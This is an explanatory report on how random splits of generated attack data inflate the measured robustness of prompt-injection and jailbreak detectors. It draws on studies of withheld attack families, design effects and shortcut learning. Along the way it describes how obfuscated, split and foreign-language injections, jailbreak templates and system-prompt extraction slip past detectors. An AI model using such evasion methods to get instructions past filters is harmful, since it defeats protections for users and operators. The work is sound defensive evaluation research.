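# Why held-out splits of generated attack variants can overstate AI robustness

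## What does a held-out test set measure, and what is an attack variant?

A held-out test set is data that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to estimate how well the model will do on new inputs. The method is standard across machine learning, including for security tools, but it has a problem there because the inputs that matter most come from people trying to get past the tool. Real examples of some attacks are also scarce, so developers often generate their own with a program or a language model, then split the output into a training part and a test part. A high score on the test part shows that the tool can handle attacks from that generator, but it is harder to tell whether the tool can handle other attacks.

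### Detectors and the attacks they face

Most of the defences discussed here are classifiers, models that label each input as an attack or harmless. Some check computer programs for malware, and others check text before it reaches a large language model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for text detectors, describes the common arrangement, in which the detector blocks whatever it classifies as malicious and forwards the rest to the language model. The detector can miss an attack, which then reaches the model, or raise a false alarm, which denies an ordinary user an answer.

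This report discusses two kinds of attack on language models, prompt injection and jailbreaks. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits how an application joins untrusted text to a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. The injection is indirect if the attacker plants the text in something the application will read, such as a web page or an email. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce.

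Most detectors compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and raise the alarm when it exceeds a threshold the developer has picked.

### What the score estimates

Developers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, use the validation set for the remaining choices, such as the threshold, and leave the test set alone until the end. The EU AI Act makes the same division, with testing data used to "confirm the expected performance of that system" before it goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). Shire and Kim, for example, split 35,000 prompts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. They used the validation prompts to set thresholds and to choose which saved version of each neural detector to use.

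The test set is kept separate from the training data because a model can memorise. With enough parameters, it can get every training example right and still learn nothing that carries over to a new one. Tuning on the test set causes the same problem more gradually, since each adjustment fits the detector a little more closely to those particular examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends, but also notes that results often transfer badly from benchmarks to the real world.

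What the trick delivers can be put exactly. Take a detector $f$ and a test set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $\ell$ be 1 when the detector is wrong and 0 when it is right. The test error is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The developer instead wants to know the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over every input the same source could supply. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for treating the error on the test set as an estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, so they can't be used for training. The test examples must also be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

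The last condition is easy to meet with generated data, but meeting it can be misleading. For a detector that is right 98% of the time on a test set as large as Shire and Kim's, the usual 95% margin of error is under half a percentage point if the examples are independent. That margin accounts only for chance variation in which examples were drawn, not for how accuracy would change if the inputs came from a different source.

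A test score predicts performance in use only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. This roughly holds for handwritten digits on envelopes, because people don't change how they write digits to cause misreadings, but attackers do change their attacks to evade detection. When a program generates the test attacks, the test distribution is that program's output. The score may then accurately estimate the detector's error on more of the same output and still poorly predict its error on the attacks that arrive next month. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish internal validity, which lets a score stand for the expected error on its own distribution, from external validity, which concerns whether the result holds on other versions of the task.

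### How 150 attacks can come from three ideas

Suppose a reading club runs a chatbot that must never reveal the ending of a novel. Its developer wants a detector for messages that try to get the ending out of it, but she has no real ones to train on. She writes three templates: one where the member claims to be the book's author, one where they ask for the ending as part of a bedtime story, and one where they ask for it one letter at a time. She fills each template with ten different titles, and a language model writes five wordings of each result. This gives her 150 attacks (3 × 10 × 5) based on only three ideas.

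The developer now splits the attacks at random, 120 for training and 30 for the test. Each template accounts for 50 of the 150 attacks, so the training set must include at least 20 from every template. Each attack also shares both its template and its novel with four others. For any given test prompt, the chance that none of those four is in the training set is about 1 in 830. If the detector catches all 30 test attacks, the developer learns that it copes with new wordings of her three ideas, but not whether it would catch a different kind of attack, such as a member asking for a crossword clue whose answer is the murderer.

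Researchers build real collections in much the same way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tests a detector on 200 attacks made by crossing five attack templates with a fixed set of harmless prompts and injected tasks. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated most of the 5,441 prompts in a dataset by pairing one of 12 task templates with one of 48 short documents and inserting a harmless or malicious instruction. Akhi's disguised attacks combine six opening phrases with five ways of encoding the text. For two types of attack with few examples, Shire and Kim had a language model write three paraphrases of each real example, and gave each paraphrase the same label as the original.

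Human attackers also work from templates, which is the best argument for taking such data seriously. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks from sources including a website where people shared and voted on them. The most popular jailbreak there on 9 June 2023 was a long preamble ending in a placeholder, where a user only had to paste in a request. Piet and colleagues accordingly describe a malicious prompt as a reusable exploit joined to a payload. A detector is useful if it recognises the exploit regardless of the payload.

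A generator is the program, set of templates, language model or attack algorithm that produces the attack examples. A variant is one of the many examples that a generator makes from a common idea, template or code base. An attack family is a group of variants that share a technique or, in malware, a code base. The reading club's developer has one generator (her templates plus the language model), 150 variants and, counted the obvious way, three families.

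But the number of families depends on how a family is defined. Posing as the author and asking for a bedtime story could both count as role play, which would leave two families. Or each pairing of template and novel could count as a family of five wordings, which would make 30. The definition matters when a tester wants to keep families whole while splitting the data. With 30 small families, the five wordings of a prompt would stay together, but all three templates could easily appear on both sides of the split.

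Shire and Kim's benchmark shows both levels in one dataset. They kept every paraphrase of a source prompt on the same side of the split. They also sorted the attacks into six types by applying a list of rules in a fixed order and using the first one that matched. The types don't overlap only because each prompt is assigned to its first match, even if it fits several types. When two annotators labelled 150 of the prompts using the written definitions, their raw agreement was about 81%, so they put roughly one prompt in five into different types.

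### Reading the scores

Almost every score in this field is calculated from four counts. The counts below are Akhi's, for a detector tested on 811 attacks and 418 harmless prompts. They are averaged over three training runs and rounded.

| | Flagged as an attack | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 533 | 278 | 811 |
| Harmless prompts | 24 | 394 | 418 |

Recall is the share of attacks the detector catches, here 533 of 811, or 65.7%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, 24 of 418, or 5.7%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, 533 of 557, or 95.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Here it is 77.9%. Accuracy is the share of all inputs the detector classifies correctly, 75.4% by these rounded counts.

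Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, so it depends on what the tester counts as the aim. Shire and Kim count every attack that gets past the detector, so their rate is 1 minus recall, or 34.3% in the table. Testers of a whole system count an attack only if the language model behind the detector then misbehaves, so their rate can be lower but never higher. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

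Precision and F1 shift with the mix of attacks and harmless inputs in the test set. Two thirds of Akhi's test prompts are attacks, so a useless rule that flags everything would have 66% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 would be 79.5%, higher than the trained detector's. Attacks may be rare in real traffic. If one message in a thousand were an attack, the detector in the table, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of about 1%, and nearly every alarm would be false. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on this mix, but they do depend on which attacks and which harmless inputs the tester chose. The effect can be large. Akhi's detector averaged 75.5% accuracy on this test, where most of the attacks were of types missing from its training data, while the same model configuration scored 100% on a random split.

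### Four things "robust" can mean

Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand attacks. This doesn't specify which attacks, so a developer who calls a defence robust may be making any of four claims.

The most modest claim is that the defence catches new variants of the attacks it trained on. In the reading club example, these would be a sixth wording or an eleventh novel in the old template. This is useful to know because attackers reuse attacks that work.

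A stronger claim is that the defence catches new families, such as the crossword clue. To test it, evaluators have to keep whole families out of the training data, so they have to decide which attacks belong to the same family.

The developer may instead mean that the defence will keep catching attacks as they appear over the coming months. Some of these attacks will use old templates that have become popular again, others will be new, and the proportions will change over time. Testing this claim requires dated examples. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month collection and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

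The strongest claim is that the defence holds against someone who adapts to it by sending a message, seeing it blocked, changing it and trying again. No dataset that predates the detector can contain these attacks, because they depend on how that detector responds. Shire and Kim leave such attackers out of their benchmark, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not craft jailbreaks to evade the detector, so even these more demanding tests do not measure whether a defence withstands adaptation. Vassilev and colleagues want the people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They observe that new defences often look very powerful but soon prove vulnerable to unforeseen types of attack.

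Success on one of these claims does not guarantee success on another. An attack family that has existed for years can still be new to a detector if the developer never collected it. An adaptive attacker may need only a small change to a familiar attack, if that change brings it below the detector's threshold.

A random split divides the examples by chance, ignoring family, source and date, so it tests only whether the detector works on more variants of known attacks. Examples from every large family and every month end up in both the training and test sets, and none of the test attacks are adapted to the detector. According to Shire and Kim, most evaluations of prompt-injection detectors report a single overall score, typically F1, on held-out data from the training distribution.

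## Why does a test set from the same generator give too high a score?

A single score on held-out data is an average over whatever attacks the test set happens to contain. To see what the average can hide, divide the attacks a detector will meet in use into those from families in its training data and those from families it has never seen. Let $u$ be the share from unseen families, $R_{\text{known}}$ the detector's recall on known families and $R_{\text{new}}$ its recall on unseen ones. Every attack belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

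$$R_{\text{use}} = (1-u)\,R_{\text{known}} + u\,R_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose the detector catches 99% of attacks from known families and 50% of attacks from new ones, and 30% of future attacks come from new families. Its recall in use is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.843. A developer whose test set contains only known families will report 0.99 and expect one attack in 100 to get through. Nearly 16 in 100 will get through, 15 of them from new families.

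The test set has its own share of attacks from unseen families, which we can call $v$. If recall on each group is the same in the test as in use, the score is too high by

$$(u - v)(R_{\text{known}} - R_{\text{new}}).$$

So the score is too high only when the test contains a smaller share of new families than real traffic does and the detector does worse on new families than on known ones. In the example, with $v = 0$, the score is 14.7 percentage points too high.

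These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody knows $u$ in advance, because attackers decide it, and $R_{\text{new}}$ depends on which new families appear. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports tests of a classifier on jailbreak types left out of its training data, one type at a time. The classifier was near perfect on three types with close relatives in the training data, but it was less likely to detect a withheld type the more distinct that type was.

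### Why a random split contains so few new families

Suppose a random split gives each example a 20% chance of landing in the test set. A family of attack variants is new to the detector only if all of them land there. For a family of $n$ variants, the probability of this is about $0.2^n$, which is 20% for a single attack, 4% for a pair, about 1 in 3,000 for five variants and 1 in 10 million for ten. Generators often produce hundreds of variants from one template, and a family that large will almost always appear in both the training and test sets.

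The error formula uses a slightly different quantity, the share of test attacks that are new. A test attack from a family of $n$ is new if its $n-1$ relatives are all in the test set too, which has a chance of about $0.2^{n-1}$. A one-off attack has no relatives, so its chance is 1. Attacks collected from real users may include many one-offs, so a random split of them does test some new families. If one-offs made up 5% of the attacks and the rest came from large families, $v$ would be about 0.05 and the score in the example would drop from 0.99 to about 0.966, which is still 12 points too high. Generated collections usually have fewer one-offs, because generators are meant to produce many examples from each idea.

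Repeating the random split doesn't correct the inflated score. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the other four. In each round, the training data still contains variants from the same family as nearly every test attack. The validation set usually comes from the same random split, so a threshold tuned on it is also tuned to those families.

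### Why thousands of variants can be weak evidence

Suppose a test set has ten families of 1,000 variants each. If the detector recognises a family's template, it will probably flag nearly all 1,000 variants, and if it doesn't, it may miss nearly all of them. After the first few results from a family, the rest add little information.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because people from the same neighbourhood also tend to give similar answers. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to the recall and precision of text classifiers. The correction uses the intra-class correlation $\rho$, the share of the total variance in the results that lies between groups rather than within them. If $\rho$ is 0, variants of one family are no more alike in their results than attacks from different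 families. If it is 1, the detector catches either all of a family or none of it. With $m$ variants per family, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

and dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. For ten families of 1,000 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.5. The 10,000 attacks are worth about 20 independent ones.

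Generating more variants barely changes this. The table gives the effective sample size for ten families at different family sizes and correlations.

| Variants per family | Total attacks | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 53 | 18 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 503 | 92 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 910 | 99 | 20 | 10 |

The effective size can't exceed the number of families divided by $\rho$, however many variants the developer adds. At a correlation of 0.5, ten variants per family give an effective size of 18, out of a maximum of 20. Adding an eleventh family would increase the effective size more than adding another 9,900 variants of the first ten families. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be easy to overlook, cuts the effective size of the largest test set in the table by nine tenths.

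The size of the correlation varies. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured its effect on three tests of language models. One test, MGSM, has the same maths questions translated into many languages, so each question forms a small family. Accounting for these families multiplied the standard error, a measure of the chance variation in a score, by 1.88. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the translated questions gave only as much precision as a little over a quarter as many independent questions. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, the equivalent figure was about a ninth. On RACE-H, which also has several questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%. Testers therefore have to estimate the correlation for their own detector and data.

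Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same correction for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts. Kaur also points out that a hundred probes count as one trial if the tester adjusts each one to the last reply. The same applies to a search algorithm that improves one attack over many steps and saves every version. Kaur calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

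Some published attack data is very repetitive. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on a public collection in which all the prompts from one attack method share the same underlying request. They differ mainly in the suffix, a string of text added to get past the model's refusals. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests, which shows whether a detector's results depend on that one request. But all 850 prompts use the same attack construction, so they count as only one attack family when assessing how well a detector handles new techniques.

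### What a perfect score can rule out

The design effect is awkward to use when the detector catches every attack in the test, because the results don't vary and so can't be used to estimate the correlation. It is simpler to ask how bad the detector could be and still get a perfect score.

If a detector misses a share $p$ of attacks, the chance that it catches $n$ independent attacks without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

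$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 10,000 independent attacks, the bound is about 0.03%. A developer using this figure would say with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most three attacks in 10,000.

Now suppose the 10,000 attacks are variants from ten families, and count a family as caught if the detector flags all its variants. Then $n$ is 10, and the bound on the share of new families the detector would miss is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%. The same perfect score is compatible with a detector that misses one new family in four. To get the bound below 5%, the developer would need 59 families, all caught, and to get it below 1%, 299. The three ideas behind the reading club's attacks would give a bound of 63%.

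The 26% limit applies only if the detector had not trained on any of the ten families. After a random split it has trained on all of them, so the test contains no new families and the result puts no limit on the share of new families the detector would miss.

The 26% bound also assumes that future families are drawn in the same way as the ten in the test. This is doubtful for attacks, since attackers keep using the techniques that succeed and drop the rest. Kaur shows how badly a test can mislead without some such assumption, and the same argument applies to detectors. A detector that fails on only one kind of attack could pass a very large test and still miss almost all real attacks, if the test source almost never produces that kind and real attackers nearly always use it.

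Some evidence suggests that test prompts come from a narrow range. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts within each set were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks.

### Near-duplicates

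A detector can reach 99% recall on known families without learning much about what makes an input an attack. The simplest way is to memorize the training examples. If a test attack differs from a training attack only in the title of a novel, the detector can classify it correctly by treating the two as the same message.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, studied this in models trained on source code, which programmers often copy from one project to another. Allamanis writes the measured score as

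$$\hat{f} = (1-d)\,\bar{f} + d\,\beta,$$

where $d$ is the share of examples that are extra copies, $\bar{f}$ the average score with each distinct example counted once, and $\beta$ the average score on the extra copies. This has the same form as the recall formula above, and again the reported figure can be far from the one a user cares about. In one experiment, a model's accuracy at predicting the names in a program was 17.7% when the test set included near-duplicates of training files and 8.6% when it did not.

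The effect grew with model size, because larger models have more capacity to memorise. As a simple check, Allamanis suggests including a method that only memorises, such as one that copies the answer from the most similar training example. If it does suspiciously well, the data probably contains duplicates.

Prompt and malware datasets have the same problem. In Akhi's random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) warns that one malware variant in the training set may let a detector identify many related variants in the test set.

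*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of how much this kind of recognition can inflate a score. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model has to diagnose the disease from walking speed, with ten recordings of each person. If the recordings are split at random, the model can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy, because the one such person in the data is, and it scores 100%. If the split keeps each person's recordings together, accuracy is roughly 50%, no better than guessing. A detector can learn to recognise the templates behind generated attacks in the same way that this model learned to recognise individual people.

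Saeb and colleagues then compared the two splits on real smartphone recordings, using a model that classified activities such as walking and sitting. With a random split, the error was about 2% however many people were in the data. With a split by person, it was 27% for two people and fell to about 7% for thirty. The random split was less misleading with more people, but even with thirty it understated the error by more than a factor of three.

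### Shortcuts

The other way to reach a high score is to use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but isn't reliably connected to what makes an input an attack. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

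They illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by at least three rules: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. It learned position. It did very well on test pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes. No random split of the original pictures could have revealed which rule it had learned, because all three give the right answer on every picture.

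Shortcuts also occur in systems meant for serious use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to predict whether a patient had it.

Networks learn shortcuts partly because shortcuts are easy to learn. With the usual training objective, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple feature that predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues also observe that collecting more data rarely removes shortcuts. This should be even more true of generated data, because a generator that leaves some mark on its first 100 attacks will probably leave it on the next 10,000.

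In the reading club, the language model that rewrites the developer's templates might put every book title in quotation marks, while members with harmless questions rarely do. A detector that flags quotation marks would then catch all 30 test attacks. It would miss the crossword clue, which mentions no title, and it would flag a harmless message that has a title in quotation marks. The test would therefore overstate recall and understate the false positive rate.

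Removing near-duplicates would not fix this. The quotation marks appear in all three templates, so even a new template could contain them if the same language model wrote the final wording. A developer who holds out whole families may still be testing the shortcut if all the families come from one generator.

Combining several datasets can also create shortcuts. If all the attacks come from some datasets and all the harmless prompts from others, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that a detector may then learn that text formatted like a certain collection of company emails is harmless.

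### When a random split is the right test

The overstatement equals $(u - v)(R_{\text{known}} - R_{\text{new}})$, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A random split can therefore give an accurate score, and sometimes it is the best test available.

A test set from the same generator can give an accurate score when future attacks come from that generator too, in about the same proportions. A company might want to block the output of one widely shared attack tool and have a large sample of that output. Allamanis describes a similar case in software. A tool that restores readable names in scrambled code will often receive copies of well-known libraries, so it should be tested on copies too. Anglin suggests asking whether the available texts are all the texts the classifier will be used on, or only a sample of them. If the classifier will never be used on texts by new authors, learning the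 existing authors' habits does no harm.

Researchers have disagreed about how far this goes. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) debates Saeb and colleagues' advice to split medical data by person. Little argues against the advice because recordings can form clusters, one for each person, and still be independent draws from a single fixed mixture. A random split then gives the training and test sets the same distribution, whereas a split by person makes their distributions differ and can leave the model without examples it needs. This argument holds if the mixture stays fixed, which would mean that future recordings come from the same people. Varoquaux favors splitting by person for diagnosing new patients, and argues more generally that the intended use should decide the split. In attack detection, a random split is justified in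 the same way only if the attack families stay the same, and attackers have good reason to change them.

Little also argues, more convincingly, that changing the split can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant but doesn't stop the model from doing so. The developer still has to fix the data or the model.

A random split is also accurate if the defence works equally well on new and known families, and some defences seem to come close. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that adjusts some of a language model's internal components. The defence rejected 96.58% of attacks after training on three families of harmful prompts, and 96.44% after training only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreak templates or optimised text. This may be because a jailbreak usually still contains a harmful request, which the defence can respond to regardless of the surrounding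 text.

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report an even smaller loss. Their detector looks for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, partly by examining how similar a user's successive messages are. They left out one attack family at a time and caught 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family on average, with no false alarms. Many extraction attacks may well share a pattern of repeated, slightly altered questions, even if their wording differs. But the experiment covered only four families, and by the calculation above, catching all four is compatible with missing up to 53% of new ones. In both of these cases, a random split would have given a similar score, but the researchers had to withhold families to find out that the defence generalised.

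A random split is still a convenient way to check that training worked, or that a code change hasn't broken anything. If recall on it suddenly falls from 99% to 90%, something has probably gone wrong, regardless of what future attacks look like. A low score is also informative, because a detector that can't catch new variants of the attacks it was trained on is unlikely to do better on unfamiliar ones.

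Using the same split to choose between two different detectors is riskier. As Allamanis warns, a larger model can gain more from memorised duplicates, so it may score higher on the test without being better at anything its users need.

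## What happens when whole attack types are withheld from training?

A tester can measure how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks by leaving some attack families out of the training data and putting them in the test set. This estimates $R_{\text{new}}$, the recall on unseen families, which a random split rarely does. Akhi did this for prompt injection and also tested familiar families in new wording, which helps separate the effect of a new family from that of new wording.

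### How Akhi set up the test

Akhi's 5,441 prompts fall into 16 categories. Most prompts combine a task, a short document and an inserted instruction. Such a prompt counts as malicious if the instruction is meant to take control of the language model, and as harmless if the instruction belongs to the document or only refines the task.

Akhi tried to remove two shortcuts from this data. A detector might learn where injected instructions usually appear, so Akhi put both malicious and harmless instructions inside the document and after it. A rule based only on position classifies 54.4% of these prompts correctly, little better than guessing. A detector might also learn to flag attack words such as "ignore" and "override", so Akhi used these words in harmless prompts too, such as a question about ignoring whitespace in a programming language.

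Three types of attack appear only in the test set: obfuscated prompts, which encode the instruction; split prompts, which break it into parts; and prompts in other languages. All three change the form of an attack but keep its malicious aim. The test set contains 488 of these attacks, 418 harmless prompts, and 323 attacks of two types that are also in the training data. Even for those two types, the documents and the wording of the attacks are new.

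Akhi's detector is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model that developers often adapt to classify text. The 75.5% accuracy on the held-out split is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. For the random split, on which the same model scored 100%, Akhi used 90% of the training pool for training and the other 10% for testing.

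The gap of almost 25 points shows that the random split missed a serious weakness, but the size of the gap depends on how many of the held-out test's attacks belong to the three withheld types. In Akhi's held-out test, 60% do, while the random test set has none because it came from the training pool.

### Which attacks did the detector miss?

Akhi repeated the three runs with the same settings and recorded the results for each type of attack. Average accuracy this time was 75.3%.

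| Attack type | In the training data? | Test attacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated | No | 300 | 18.2% |
| Split | No | 180 | 88.1% |
| Other languages | No | 8 | 75.0% |
| Instruction inside the document | Yes | 190 | 100% |
| Instruction after the document | Yes | 133 | 100% |

The two familiar attack types serve as a control. The detector caught every attack of these types in all three runs, even though the documents and wording were new to it. If new wording alone had caused the failures, the detector should have missed some of these attacks too. It missed only attacks of the withheld types, so their absence from training is the likely cause.

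Akhi doesn't mention separating the 12 task templates between training and test data, so many test prompts may have the same opening lines as training prompts. This is unlikely to explain the perfect recall, because harmless prompts use the same templates and so can't be told apart from attacks by their opening lines.

The withheld types explain the missed attacks, but new wording also caused some errors on harmless prompts. The detector flagged 21.5% of the harmless instructions inside documents. These were its only false alarms, and they made up about one in nine of its errors.

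These results fit the recall formula from the previous section. Weighted by their numbers, the withheld types had a recall of about 45%, and they made up 60% of the test attacks:

$$0.40 \times 1.00 + 0.60 \times 0.45 = 0.67.$$

A developer who tested only the familiar types would have reported a recall of 100%, which is 33 points too high for this mix of attacks. If only one attack in ten came from the withheld types, and recall on those stayed at 45%, the reported recall would be 5.5 points too high.

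The average also hides a large difference between attack types. The detector might have seemed to generalise fairly well if Akhi had withheld only split prompts, but it would have seemed to fail almost completely if Akhi had withheld only obfuscated ones. Akhi doesn't test why, but perhaps split prompts keep more of the wording the detector had learned to recognise. The result for other languages is based on eight prompts, so it is very weak evidence.

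*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread in a published detector, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard. The detector caught 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain language. When the researchers rewrote the same requests using three jailbreak methods that they considered absent from its training data, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. Because the requests stayed the same, the change in form must have caused the loss.

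Withholding a type doesn't always hurt performance this much. The lowest recall on a withheld type in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* was 92%, and *BASIS* (2026) reports that small classifiers trained on one of six attack types transferred well to the other five. Akhi's three types all change the form of an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a new kind of persuasion in plain English.

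### Do more data and larger models help?

Akhi next varied one factor at a time. The detector scored 76.2% on the held-out test with a quarter of the training data, 72.0% with half, and 75.5% with all of it. Quadrupling the data with prompts from the same categories and templates made no clear difference.

Model size had no consistent effect either. The smallest version of DeBERTa-v3 that Akhi tried scored 80.4%, the next 73.2% and the largest 75.5%. But the standard deviation between runs was more than 10 points for the two smaller models, and each model had only three runs, so a moderate benefit from size could easily go unnoticed.

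In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained detectors from language models of five sizes and tested them on jailbreak techniques missing from the training data. Larger models were consistently more robust. For detectors that read the user's message, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also shrank as the model grew. More training data helped substantially, and altering the training examples in more ways generally helped too.

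The difference may come from variety in the training data. Sharma and colleagues translated, paraphrased and otherwise transformed their training examples, and used a language model to write new attacks based on known techniques. A larger sample of such data can contain more kinds of attack. Akhi's experiment added similar prompts and used much smaller models, so it doesn't show that data and model size are unimportant in general.

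### What can 24 examples of a new type do?

Adding examples of the withheld types had a far larger effect. Akhi moved 24 of these attacks, 15 obfuscated and 9 split, into the training set and tested the detector on the remaining attacks of these two types and the 418 harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The starting figure is lower than 75.5% because this test leaves out the attacks of familiar types. Accuracy was 95.7% with 48 examples and 95.5% with 120, so adding more than 24 brought no further gain in this test.

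This might have been memorisation of templates. Akhi made the obfuscated prompts from 30 combinations of opening phrase and encoding, and the split prompts from 20 combinations of similar parts. Even 24 random examples can include many of those parts, so the remaining attacks would closely resemble the training examples, as in a random split.

To check, Akhi ran a separate test in which the 24 added examples used only some of the phrases, encodings and other parts. The test attacks, about 147 in each run, used only the others. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the detector caught every attack in every run. Accuracy was about the same, 97.2%, on attacks that reused parts from the added examples, so the gain didn't depend on having seen the same templates.

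Shire and Kim's result fits this. They trained the same base model on data that included obfuscated attacks, and it caught 98.7% of 405 held-out ones. That figure is only loosely comparable to the 18.2% recall of Akhi's detector before the extra training, because the two studies used different data and obfuscation methods.

### Had the detector learned to recognise attacks or encoded text?

The results of the template test have another possible explanation. None of the 418 harmless prompts in the test set was encoded or split, so a detector could get a high score by flagging every encoded or split prompt, regardless of the instruction it contained.

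Akhi tested this with 200 additional prompts, whose encodings and split structures do not appear in the original dataset. Half the prompts in each form were malicious and the rest were harmless. The table shows the share of prompts the detector flagged as attacks before and after training on the 24 examples.

| Prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, malicious | 23.3% | 96.0% |
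| Encoded, harmless | 8.0% | 90.7% |
| Split, malicious | 96.0% | 100% |
| Split, harmless | 23.3% | 64.7% |

Before the extra training, the detector let most encoded prompts through, including the malicious ones. Afterwards it flagged nearly all of them, and the share of harmless encoded prompts it correctly let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. It had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack, because every encoded prompt in its training data was an attack.

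On these balanced sets, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy fell from about 58% to 53% on encoded prompts and from about 86% to 68% on split prompts. The 24 examples that raised accuracy by 30 points on the main test made the detector worse at telling malicious prompts from harmless ones in both forms.

How much this matters depends on the application. The reading club from the earlier example could probably block every encoded message without annoying many members, but a programming assistant that did the same would refuse a lot of ordinary work. The developer can't tell from the 96.5% figure which kind of detector she has. Withholding attack types tests whether a detector recognises unfamiliar attacks, but the test also needs harmless inputs in the same unfamiliar forms.

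One remedy, which Akhi proposes as future work, is to add harmless encoded and split prompts to the training data. Shire and Kim's results suggest that this may solve only part of the problem, because a detector can also fail on kinds of harmless prompts it hasn't seen. They trained detectors on additional harmless prompts that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similarly written test prompts, but the false positive rate on harmless prompts about security topics from public collections remained far above their 10% target. Adding more of the same harmless examples didn't close the gap, and they didn't test whether examples closer to those public prompts would.

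### Why did a published detector score 93.6%?

Akhi also ran three published detectors on the held-out split without training them further. The best, from the security company Protect AI, scored 93.6%, 18 points higher than Akhi's own detector, although both started from the same base model. The Protect AI detector caught all 300 obfuscated attacks and 99.4% of the split attacks. It did worse on the types that Akhi's detector had trained on, catching 78.9% of the attacks inside documents and 80.5% of the attacks after documents.

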